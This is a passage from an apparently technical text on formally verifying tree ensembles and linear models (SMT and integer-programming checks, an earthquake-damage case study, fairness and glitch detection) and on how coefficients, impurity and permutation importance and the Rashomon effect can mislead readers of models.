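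| 3 | 0–90 | 40–100 | refuse | (output allowed) |
| 4 | 90–200 | 40–100 | approve | incomes of 90–200, debt shares of 50–100% |

Leaf 4 breaks the policy. The counterexamples are exactly the people who earn at least 90 thousand and spend at least half of it on debt.

A linear model needs only one calculation, the same worst-case calculation that tests a sufficient reason. For a whole region, the largest score comes from setting each feature to whichever end its coefficient favours:

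largest score = *b* + sum of max(*wᵢuᵢ*, *wᵢvᵢ*),

where *b* is the intercept and the *wᵢ* are the coefficients. If even this score is too low for approval, the model refuses everyone in the region.

Suppose the lender approves an applicant when −3 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt share is at least zero, with income in thousands and debt share in percent. Among people with debt shares of 50% or more, the score is highest at an income of 200 thousand, the maximum, and a debt share of 50%. That score is −3 + 10 − 2 = 5, so the model approves this person and breaks the policy. If the lender only takes applications from people who earn up to 90 thousand, the highest score is −3 + 4.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the same formula meets the policy.

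Other requirements compare two inputs. A *monotonicity* requirement might be that a higher debt share must never turn a refusal into an approval. The linear model meets this requirement because its coefficient for debt share is negative. For the tree, a checker looks for a refusing leaf and an approving leaf that cover some of the same incomes, where the approving leaf allows a higher debt share. No pair in this tree qualifies (leaves 1 and 4, for example, share no incomes), so the tree meets this requirement, although it breaks the earlier one.

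### Why many trees are harder than one

A *tree ensemble* adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. Examples include random forests and the models built with XGBoost, a popular library for gradient boosting. An input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the prediction combines those leaves' outputs, so a checker has to consider combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with 24 leaves each have about 10¹³⁸ combinations. Many are impossible because no input could pass all the tests involved, but there is no known quick way to identify them.

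Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete. Their proof converts 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, into a question about an ensemble. Each clause, such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", becomes a small tree. With 13 clauses, each tree gives −13 if the input makes its clause false and 1 otherwise. An input that satisfies every clause has a total of 13, while one that fails any clause has a total of at most 12 − 13 = −1. A fast method for checking ensembles would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

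Shallow trees don't always help. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, studied whether changing one chosen feature, with all others fixed, can ever change the decision. They proved this question NP-hard even when every tree has a single test. The ensembles in their proof use only yes/no features, so they are also linear models. Take a small one with the score

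3*x* + 5*y* + 8*z* + *t* − 10.5.

Feature *t* can change the sign only if the first three terms add up to exactly 10. Their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16, so *t* never affects a decision, although anyone who saw its coefficient of 1 would assume that it could. If the constant were −11.5, *t* would matter, because 3 + 8 = 11. With many features, there are too many combinations to try, as there are when counting the inputs a linear model approves.

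### How solvers search

Solvers can still check many of the models that people train. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, for example, extends a SAT solver to formulas with arithmetic. The checker writes each tree as nested if-then-else expressions, sums them, and adds the negation of the specification, which states that the input lies in the region and the output is the forbidden one. The solver then either returns a counterexample or proves there is none.

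Integer programming solves the same problem with optimisation software. Kantchelian and colleagues give each test a variable that equals 1 if the test holds and 0 otherwise, and each leaf a variable that equals 1 if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Constraints ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, that this leaf matches the results of the tests on its path, and that the tests are consistent with each other, so that "income below 20" implies "income below 90". The ensemble's output is a weighted sum of the leaf variables. Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to find the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that would change its classification. Tree ensembles were the least robust to such changes of all the models they compared, despite competitive accuracy.

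### Four rules about earthquake damage

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tests what this kind of proof adds to inspecting a model. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or another open edge, called a free face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground spread at 42% of them. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope of the ground, and the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking as a multiple of gravity (*g*).

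Kumar wrote four specifications:

- **A.** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model must not predict spreading.
- **B.** Stronger shaking, with everything else equal, must never lower the predicted risk.
- **C.** If the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and the shaking is below 0.35 *g*, the model must not predict spreading.
- **D.** The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

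Any model that meets C also meets D. Kumar included D to see whether a breach of C persists where spreading is least plausible.

A toy ensemble of two trees shows how the solver works. The first tree tests whether groundwater is shallower than 2.5 m, then whether shaking is below 0.42 *g*. For deep groundwater, it outputs −0.1 under weak shaking and 0.05 under strong shaking. The second tree outputs 0.2 for sites within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 for all others. The model predicts spreading when the total is above zero. To test requirement A, the solver assumes groundwater deeper than 5 m, which rules out the first tree's shallow-groundwater branch. Strong shaking near a free face then gives 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so A fails. One counterexample is a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 *g*. Weak shaking near a free face also violates A, with a total of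 −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1.

The main XGBoost model had 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. Kumar compared it with explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which here had a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features. He also trained versions of both with monotone constraints, which force a feature's effect to run in one direction.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
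| XGBoost, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone in groundwater, distance and shaking | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The unconstrained XGBoost model broke all four rules, and the solver found each counterexample in less than a second. Proving B for the constrained version took 480 seconds when the solver compared two inputs across the whole ensemble. Kumar cut this to 0.6 seconds by checking the 100 trees one at a time, because if no tree lowers its output as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. If a tree fails this check, the ensemble may still satisfy B, because other trees might offset the decrease.

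Monotone constraints did not guarantee A because they fix the direction of an effect but not its size. Deeper groundwater always lowers the predicted risk in the constrained models, but not always by enough to outweigh a nearby free face. In the EBM with all four constraints, the solver found a site with groundwater at 5.003 m, only 3 m from a free face, where the predicted chance of spreading was 50.3%. Kumar calls this a thin margin, but other violations may be larger, because the solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst. This site had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 *g*. Because the model's predicted risk never falls as slope or shaking increases, an otherwise identical site with a steeper slope or stronger shaking must score at least as high.

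Moving the cut-off might fix the remaining breach. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, met a clinical safety requirement just by tuning the cut-off at which an ensemble makes a positive prediction. Raising the constrained EBM's cut-off until no site with deep groundwater exceeds it would satisfy A, but the model would then miss more sites that do spread.

The constraints had already lowered accuracy considerably. Since 58% of the sites did not spread, a model that always predicts "no spreading" would be right about 58% of the time. The fully constrained EBM loses more than half of the unconstrained EBM's advantage over that baseline. Of the 33 variants Kumar trained, those with monotone constraints scored between 67% and 71%, and the rest between 74% and 84%. Some of the unconstrained models' extra accuracy may have come from patterns specific to the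 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The test sites are from the same earthquake as the training sites, so we can't tell from the scores how much of it would carry over to another earthquake.

### What a reader of the curves would have caught

Inspecting the EBM's curves revealed a fault. The curve for shaking dips near 0.42 *g*, where stronger shaking lowers the predicted risk. Hsiao and colleagues had noticed the dip in earlier work and redrawn that part of the curve by hand, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Kumar found the same fault when checking B, and counted 272 segments of the curve where predicted risk falls as shaking increases.

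The breach of A is much harder to see. At a site with groundwater at the 5 m limit and a free face 5 m away, the model predicts spreading with 84% confidence. The groundwater curve looks right, since deep water lowers the prediction, but the other terms outweigh it. If the model had only single-feature curves, a reader could find the breach as in a linear model, by adding up the highest point that each curve reaches within the region. The EBM also has six two-feature surfaces whose peaks may lie in different places, so the reader can't simply add the highest points. The solver also found breaches of C and D in this model, at 53% and 51%.

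Testing many inputs can miss such faults too. Kumar spent 184 seconds evaluating the unconstrained XGBoost model on an even grid of 1.6 billion points and found no breach of C. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip about 5 m wide just past the 2.5 km limit. A breach this small, with a predicted chance of 54%, would hardly matter to an engineer, but it shows that passing 1.6 billion tests did not prove that the model met C.

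The EBM is easier for people to read than the 100 trees, but it was slower to verify. The solver took 1,331 seconds to find the EBM's breach of C, because the EBM's curves and surfaces translate into a much larger formula than the trees do. A model therefore does not have to be readable for someone to prove things about it, since the solver's answers about the trees are exact even though nobody could follow their 2,380 leaves by eye.

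A post hoc explanation did not reveal one of the more serious breaches. The unconstrained XGBoost model assigned a 91% chance of spreading to a site with groundwater at 5.65 m. SHAP attributed +1.67 of the score to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater depth. Groundwater depth, the feature that makes this prediction a breach, therefore ranked last of the four. Kumar argues that an engineer would find the explanation reasonable. SHAP may well have described the model correctly, since the model's fault is that groundwater counted for so little. But a ranking puts features that have little influence on the model at the bottom, where readers are least likely to look. Anyone who knew the rule could have caught this breach from the input and the prediction alone.

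### Fairness and sudden jumps in larger ensembles

Fairness often requires a model to make the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues developed a check for this in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025), which covers binary decisions. Its successor, by Varshney and colleagues, handles more than two classes and ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. They tested it on 36 ensembles trained on 18 data sets.

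A counterexample may be an input that would never occur. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, Varshney and colleagues found two meaningless blobs that the model classifies as a 3 and an 8. They therefore steered the search towards inputs that resemble the training data, and found a pair that is more useful to a developer. Both images look like a 3 to a person, but the model classifies the second, which differs from the first in 20 pixels, as an 8 with high confidence. If the search excludes unusual inputs altogether, finding no counterexample proves nothing about those inputs.

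A single counterexample also doesn't show how common the problem is. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, calculate the share of all possible inputs for which changing a protected feature would change the decision. Their XGBoost models had 50 trees of depth 3. On the German credit data, changing gender could alter the decision for 2.2% of inputs. In a model of bank marketing, changing age could alter it for 8.2%. In a model that predicts income from census data, changing race or gender never altered the prediction. That last result is limited, because any model that never tests race or gender would produce it, even if other features stand in for them. The percentages also count combinations of feature values rather than people, and some combinations may be very rare.

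The affected share was only 0.04% for changes of age on the German data. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 cases in an hour. Zhao and colleagues mapped the whole affected region in 27 seconds and could then draw about a million cases from it.

Counting examples is harder than finding one, because a program can't stop at the first one it finds. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, compute an approximate count to save time, with a guaranteed limit on the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. They divide the inputs into regions where the model's output is constant and estimate how many are sensitive to a protected feature. Their 3,194 test problems used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 6.

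Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a different fault, the *glitch*, where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. For example, a university's model might reject an applicant with a grade of 8.6, accept one with 8.65 and reject one with 8.7. An ordinary pass mark also separates people with nearly equal grades, but it isn't a glitch because the decision changes only once as the grade rises.

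Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted chance of malignancy fell and then rose again within a tiny range of one measure of cell shape, although greater deformity usually indicates a higher risk. Three oncologists independently confirmed the anomaly. Detecting glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth 4, but the search usually finished within about an hour and a half on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. On one model, integer programming took an average of 0.8 seconds per feature, while an SMT solver took 1,149 seconds. On several larger models, the SMT solver never finished within the time limit.

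### Proofs about a tree that imitates a neural network

Because neural networks are hard to check, some researchers have used trees instead. Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network's policy. VIPER runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each situation that comes up, and retrains the tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, compared with 7,967 nodes for an earlier method without the weighting.

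Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler version of Pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball off the floor. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests, but an SMT solver found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They fixed this in two ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer move in that situation and by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair alone, the solver proved that the player never loses. Every check took about five seconds or less.

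The original network did not fail on that counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether it failed on other inputs. Because the tree and the network can behave differently, the proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network. This does not matter if the tree replaces the network, as they propose.

If the network still makes the decisions, a proof about the tree covers it only in situations where the two choose the same action. As with Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations, nobody can usually tell where the two disagree, and the network could break the rule in any of those situations. A margin can help when the outputs are scores. If the tree's score stays at least *m* below the forbidden level throughout a region, and the network's score always differs from the tree's by less than *m* there, then the network obeys the rule too. But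 the second condition is a claim about the network on every input in the region, so proving it requires analysing the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

A tree that is easy to verify may be too large to understand. For the 769-node tree, a program took under three seconds to work out how far a given game situation could change before the tree's move might change. A tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four such situations and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deep trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability, because people can't carry out the computations themselves.

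*Verification* can also mean something much weaker than proof. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) applies tree-based checks to mobile networks that use Open RAN, a design for the radio part of a network that lets operators combine software from different suppliers. In the paper's example, a reinforcement-learning agent divides radio capacity every 250 milliseconds among three "slices" of traffic: mobile broadband, communication between machines, and connections that need very short delays. Formal solvers are too slow for checks at that pace. The researchers instead used XGBoost to train a tree-based verifier that predicts a user's slice from the user's traffic measurements, which are the agent's inputs. The verifier was right 82% of the time for an agent that favours high data rates and 91% for one that favours short delays.

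A mismatch can alert an operator that traffic has drifted or that a configuration has gone wrong. But the verifier predicts the slice, which the operator already knows, rather than the agent's action. Its accuracy mainly shows that the three kinds of traffic look different, which is weak evidence that the agent treats each one properly. Soundrarajan and colleagues say that the method checks for consistent behaviour and offers no formal guarantees.

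### What the proof leaves out

Even a complete proof about the right model covers only the inputs in its stated range. Kumar's range includes 7,289 of the 7,291 sites, but it only includes shaking up to 0.57 *g*, so the proofs don't cover stronger shaking. In the cart-pole problem, a controller has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps, but their proof doesn't cover later steps and assumes a simplified version of the physics.

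The formula also has to match the software. XGBoost stores its numbers with limited precision and keeps a starting score separate from the trees, so a formula that overlooked either could give wrong answers. Kumar ran every counterexample through the real model to confirm it. A proof that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, so it depends entirely on the formula being right.

Someone also has to choose the rules. Kumar based the 5 m limit in A on research that found negligible surface damage once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, and says the thresholds suit Christchurch and would need adjusting elsewhere. He describes the four specifications as necessary conditions, so a model could meet them all and still be wrong about a site. In the extreme case, a model that predicts "no spreading" everywhere provably satisfies all four but misses every site that spread.

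## What coefficients and importance scores say about the data

The coefficients of a simple, accurate model can explain its predictions faithfully and still mislead the many people who read them as a description of the data. A training algorithm chooses coefficients that make the total accurate, and a coefficient that improves the total may describe its own feature badly. For example, a large positive coefficient for savings in a lending model does not necessarily mean that savings help people repay.

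### A useful feature with no link to the outcome

Take an outcome *y* and some noise *n*, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The data contain two features:

*x₁* = *y* + *n* and *x₂* = *n*.

The first feature, *x₁*, is the outcome *y* plus noise, and the second, *x₂*, is that noise alone. The best linear model is *x₁* − *x₂*, which equals *y* exactly. Without *x₂*, the best model is half of *x₁*, with a mean squared error of 0.5. So *x₂* is very useful alongside *x₁*, although it is uncorrelated with *y* and would be useless on its own.

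The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the model gives the two features weights of equal size and, for a given *x₁*, predicts a lower *y* when *x₂* is higher. In the data, however, the two features do not matter equally, and a high *x₂* does not go with a low *y*.

Statisticians call a feature like *x₂* a *suppressor variable*. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example to warn brain researchers. One sensor picks up brain activity mixed with a heartbeat, a second picks up only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second signal from the first. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

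*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version in which a marker in the body reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. Suppose the four groups below are equally common.

| Patient | Marker | Marker − 4 × (woman) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 10 | 10 |
| Sick man | 14 | 14 |
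| Healthy woman | 14 | 10 |
| Sick woman | 18 | 14 |

The marker alone can't separate sick men from healthy women, so no rule based only on it is right more than 75% of the time. A linear model that subtracts 4 for women and diagnoses the disease when the score is 12 or more is always right. Half of each sex has the disease, but a clinician who saw the −4 might conclude that women are less prone to it.

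A decision tree has the same problem. It can classify everyone below 12 as healthy and everyone above 16 as sick, then split those in between by sex. In this tree, sex accounts for half of the impurity importance.

The model in this example fails fairness checks that look for two people who differ only in a protected feature and get different decisions, because it gives a man and a woman with the same marker value of 14 different diagnoses. Yet it diagnoses equal shares of men and women, and without the sex feature it would misdiagnose one of the two groups at 14. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem in hiring. A non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model treats the attribute as information about job performance, or that it is removing the attribute's influence from other features, and the weight alone isn't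 enough to tell which.

### The Haufe correction

Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper gives a simple repair, which is to multiply the weights by the features' covariance matrix. In the first example, *x₁* has variance 2, *x₂* has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation is

- for *x₁*: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for *x₂*: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The corrected scores are (1, 0), so the feature with no link to the outcome gets a score of zero. Each score is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. In the marker example, the output is 10 for every healthy patient and 14 for every sick one, regardless of sex, so sex also scores zero.

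A classifier is a backward model, which infers an outcome from the measurements that the outcome produced. A forward model describes how the outcome shows up in each measurement, which is what a scientist usually wants to know. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the backward model's output. The forward model's coefficients are the corrected scores divided by the variance of that output (1 in the first example). The original weights are proportional to these coefficients only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

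In another of their examples, the classes differ only in the first feature, but the optimal weights give the second feature twice the weight of the first. Scale accounts for part of this, because the second feature varies much less. If both features had a standard deviation of 1, the second would get a little under half the weight of the first, which is still far too much for a feature that carries no information about the class.

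The correction has limits as well. In a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's covariance with the prediction is the same as its covariance with the outcome, so the corrected scores can be computed from the data without any model. They also leave out part of how the model computes its prediction. Anyone who used (1, 0) as coefficients would predict *x₁* and get the wrong answer. Finally, a feature can get a high corrected score just because it accompanies the real cause.

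Brain-imaging studies still use the method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of connections between brain regions, applied it to each training sample and averaged the results over 40 splits of the data.

### Simulations with known answers

To test which explanation methods assign importance to suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated data where they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They made 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. A signal that differed between the classes appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right pixels therefore contained no information about the class, but could help a model remove the distractor from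 the upper-left pixels.

They trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each set and scored each explanation method on how reliably it ranked signal pixels above the rest. Random ranking would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the Haufe correction scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. The raw weights also highlighted the upper-right corner. Permutation importance rated that corner as more important than the lower left, which contained only signal.

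In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how several explanation methods behave on two features whose noise can be correlated, when only one of the features differs between the classes. The optimal weight on the other feature is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and that feature's permutation importance rises as the correlation gets stronger.

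Whether these are failures depends on what the reader wants to know. A method that describes the model should highlight the upper-right pixels, because the model uses them. Wilming and colleagues' 2021 paper distinguishes the features that influence a model from those related to the outcome, and argues that people read explanations to find the features related to the outcome. Its example comes from the LIME paper, in which a doctor decides whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the symptoms that LIME highlights. The objection is fair, because the doctor is comparing those symptoms with medical knowledge. If LIME highlighted a suppressor, the doctor might reject a good model or come to believe something false about flu.

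In an April 2026 revision of their 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues call on researchers to define formally what an explanation is for before designing a method, and then to test the method against known answers. As a minimum condition, they propose the *statistical association property*, which requires that any feature a method marks as important be statistically associated with the outcome. They apply the same criticism to interpretable models, arguing that nobody can interpret even a simple one unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. A sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of them may be a suppressor.

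They also warn about using such a model to advise people who want a different decision. In the first example, lowering *x₂* raises the score without changing *y*. A bank that gave advice this way could help an applicant get a loan without making the applicant any more likely to repay it.

The association condition is too strict for some purposes. Suppose a disease strikes people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people with a given variant are ill, and so are half of those without it, so neither variant alone is associated with the disease, even though the two together determine it completely. A method that met the condition would have to ignore both variants, yet Haufe and colleagues list finding genes that act in combination as one purpose of explanation.

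### Units, overlapping features and missing causes

Coefficients depend on units, as Rousseeuw's example of car lengths in metres and millimetres showed. The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, which puts every feature on the same scale, but the result then depends on the population. Suppose two towns both use the lending formula −3 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt share. In the first town, income has a standard deviation of 40 thousand and debt share one of 10 points, so the standardised coefficients are 2 and −0.4, and income looks far more important. In the second, the standard deviations are 10 thousand and 25 points, so the standardised coefficients are 0.5 and −1, and debt share looks more important.

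Features that overlap cause a worse problem, *collinearity*. Suppose a lender records income twice, once from the applicant (*x₁*) and once from the employer (*x₂*), and fits *ax₁* + *bx₂* to three past cases. In the first case, both records are 1 and the outcome is 2. In the second, both are 2 and the outcome is 4. In the third, *x₁* is 3 and *x₂* is 3.1. The table shows how the fitted coefficients depend on the third outcome.

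| Third outcome | *a* | *b* | Prediction for (2, 2) | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 8 |
| 6.0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 6.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A change of 0.4 in one outcome reverses the signs of both coefficients. This reversal doesn't change the prediction for applicants whose two records agree, but it lowers the prediction from 8 to 0 for someone with records of 3 and 1. The past cases include nobody like this, so they can't show which formula is right.

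Larger samples make coefficient estimates more precise, but collinearity offsets some of this gain. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. This factor is about 10 when *r* is 0.95 and about 50 when *r* is 0.99.

Leaving a cause out of a model can change the other coefficients, however much data there is. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) cites a study of hospitals in which complications after surgery were associated with higher death rates until the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were. Suppose that 1% of mild cases and 10% of severe cases die, with or without complications, and that 5% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases have complications. A hospital where 80% of cases are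 mild then has a complication rate of 12% and a death rate of 2.8%. One where 20% are mild has rates of 33% and 8.2%. A line through the two hospitals gives complications a positive coefficient of about 0.26, but that coefficient is zero in a model that includes severity.

The sign can change too. Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points and severe illness raises it by 10. If 90% of treated patients are severely ill and only 10% of untreated ones are, a model with both features gives treatment a coefficient of −2. If severity is missing, the coefficient becomes +6, because treated patients were much sicker to begin with. (A model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk made a similar mistake.)

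Even when the real cause is in the data, a tree may not use it. Strobl and colleagues point out that the algorithm picks the first test by evaluating one feature at a time. A feature that has no effect of its own but is highly correlated with the real cause can score almost as well, and may end up at the root.

### Why impurity importance favours features with many values

Trees are also biased toward features that can be split in more ways, and this bias does not depend on correlation. A feature with two categories can divide the cases into two groups in only one way. With four categories there are 7 ways, with ten 511, and with twenty 524,287. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a feature with more possible splits has more chances to produce a good one by luck.

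Suppose 120 people each toss a coin, and a meaningless feature sorts them into 20 groups of six. By chance, most groups will have unequal numbers of heads and tails. Splitting the mostly-heads groups from the mostly-tails groups will "predict" about 66% of the tosses correctly. A real two-category feature that raises the chance of heads from 40% in one category to 60% in the other would get only about 60% right, so the algorithm would tend to split on the meaningless feature.

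In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured the effect in random forests. Each simulated data set had 120 cases, a yes/no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, no feature was related to the outcome, so a sound measure should have scored them alike. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

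In the second experiment, only the two-category feature affected the outcome. The effect was strong, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. Yet the feature's average impurity importance was only slightly higher than when it had no effect, and the measure did not identify it as the relevant feature.

The bias also affects individual trees. Strobl and colleagues compared two programs and found that the standard one was biased toward features with many categories, while the other, which chooses features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, was not. For someone reading a small tree, this matters more than a distorted score, because the bias influences which tests appear in the tree. For example, a tree may include a test on an applicant's occupation because occupation has twenty values.

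Other fixes correct the score itself and take less computation. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a version of impurity importance that removes the bias towards features with many categories and takes barely longer to compute. It corrects the ranking of features but doesn't change the tests in a tree that has already been trained.

### What shuffling repairs and what it distorts

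Permutation importance removes much of this bias. A random forest trains each tree on a sample of the cases, so the program can shuffle a feature's values among the remaining cases and measure how much accuracy falls. If the tree used a feature only to fit noise, that feature won't help predict the remaining cases, and shuffling it won't reduce accuracy on average. In Strobl and colleagues' first experiment, the average permutation importance of every feature was close to zero.

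The scores still varied most for features with many categories, so a meaningless feature could rank first in a single run. The table shows how often permutation importance ranked the one meaningful feature first among the five. The unbiased forest chooses its splits with the statistical test and draws its samples without replacement, because drawing the same case twice also creates spurious associations.

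| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Unbiased forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

Correlated features distort permutation importance in a different way. Shuffling a feature breaks its links with the other features as well as its link with the outcome, and the score reflects both. In a 2008 paper, Strobl and colleagues simulated an outcome from twelve features. Four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent features had coefficients of the same sizes, −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the remaining four had no effect. Over 500 runs, permutation importance greatly overstated the importance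 of the correlated group.

Their partial remedy is *conditional* permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar on the features correlated with it. Features with equally large coefficients then got almost equal scores, though the method still slightly overrated the weaker members of the correlated group. On real data about which protein fragments bind to a target molecule, one property rose from 11th to 7th in the ranking and overtook two others whose scores had depended on their correlation with influential features.

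Ordinary shuffling also creates cases that can't exist. In the marker example, it produces women with a marker of 10 and men with a marker of 18. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who graduated before they were born. A model has learned nothing about such cases, so its errors on them are a poor guide to how it performs on real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this extrapolation as a significant source of error in flexible models. It recommends retraining the model after each shuffle or shuffling conditionally, both of which take more computing.

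Borgonovo and colleagues propose several repairs. One converts each feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and converts the result back. The new values stay within the range of the real ones. The shuffled cases provably follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula (a standard model of how variables depend on each other) describes the features, which may not be true of real data.

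Conditional shuffling measures only how much a feature adds to what the other features already provide. If two features are exact copies, shuffling one among cases with the same value of the other changes nothing, so both score zero even if the model relies heavily on the information they share.

It also does not remove suppressors. If *y* and *n* follow bell curves, the scores for the model *x₁* − *x₂* are as follows.

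| Score | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Increase in mean squared error after ordinary shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Increase after conditional shuffling | 2 | 1 |
| Haufe correction | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The coefficients describe the formula, and the two shuffling scores measure how much accuracy the model would lose without a feature's correct values. Only the last row shows which feature is associated with the outcome.

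### Many different models with nearly the same accuracy

A training algorithm returns only one model, but several very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best one.

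Small trees show the effect clearly. Suppose a lender wants a tree with a single test and has records of 100 past applicants. A test of savings classifies 80 of them correctly and a test of home ownership 79, so the algorithm chooses savings. If the lender deletes two applicants whom only the savings test got right, the algorithm chooses home ownership instead, by 79 to 78. Deleting two records has changed the reason for every decision, and it may have changed many of the decisions too. If the two tests are never wrong about the same applicant, they disagree about 41 of the original 100.

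Strobl and colleagues note in both papers that single trees are unstable in this way. Random forests make use of the instability by averaging over many different trees, but that doesn't help someone who has to inspect a single tree.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 to measure a feature's importance across the whole set of good models. Their *model class reliance* is the range from the feature's lowest importance in any of these models to its highest. Xin, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) that a feature with a high minimum is important to every good model, and one with a low maximum is important to none.

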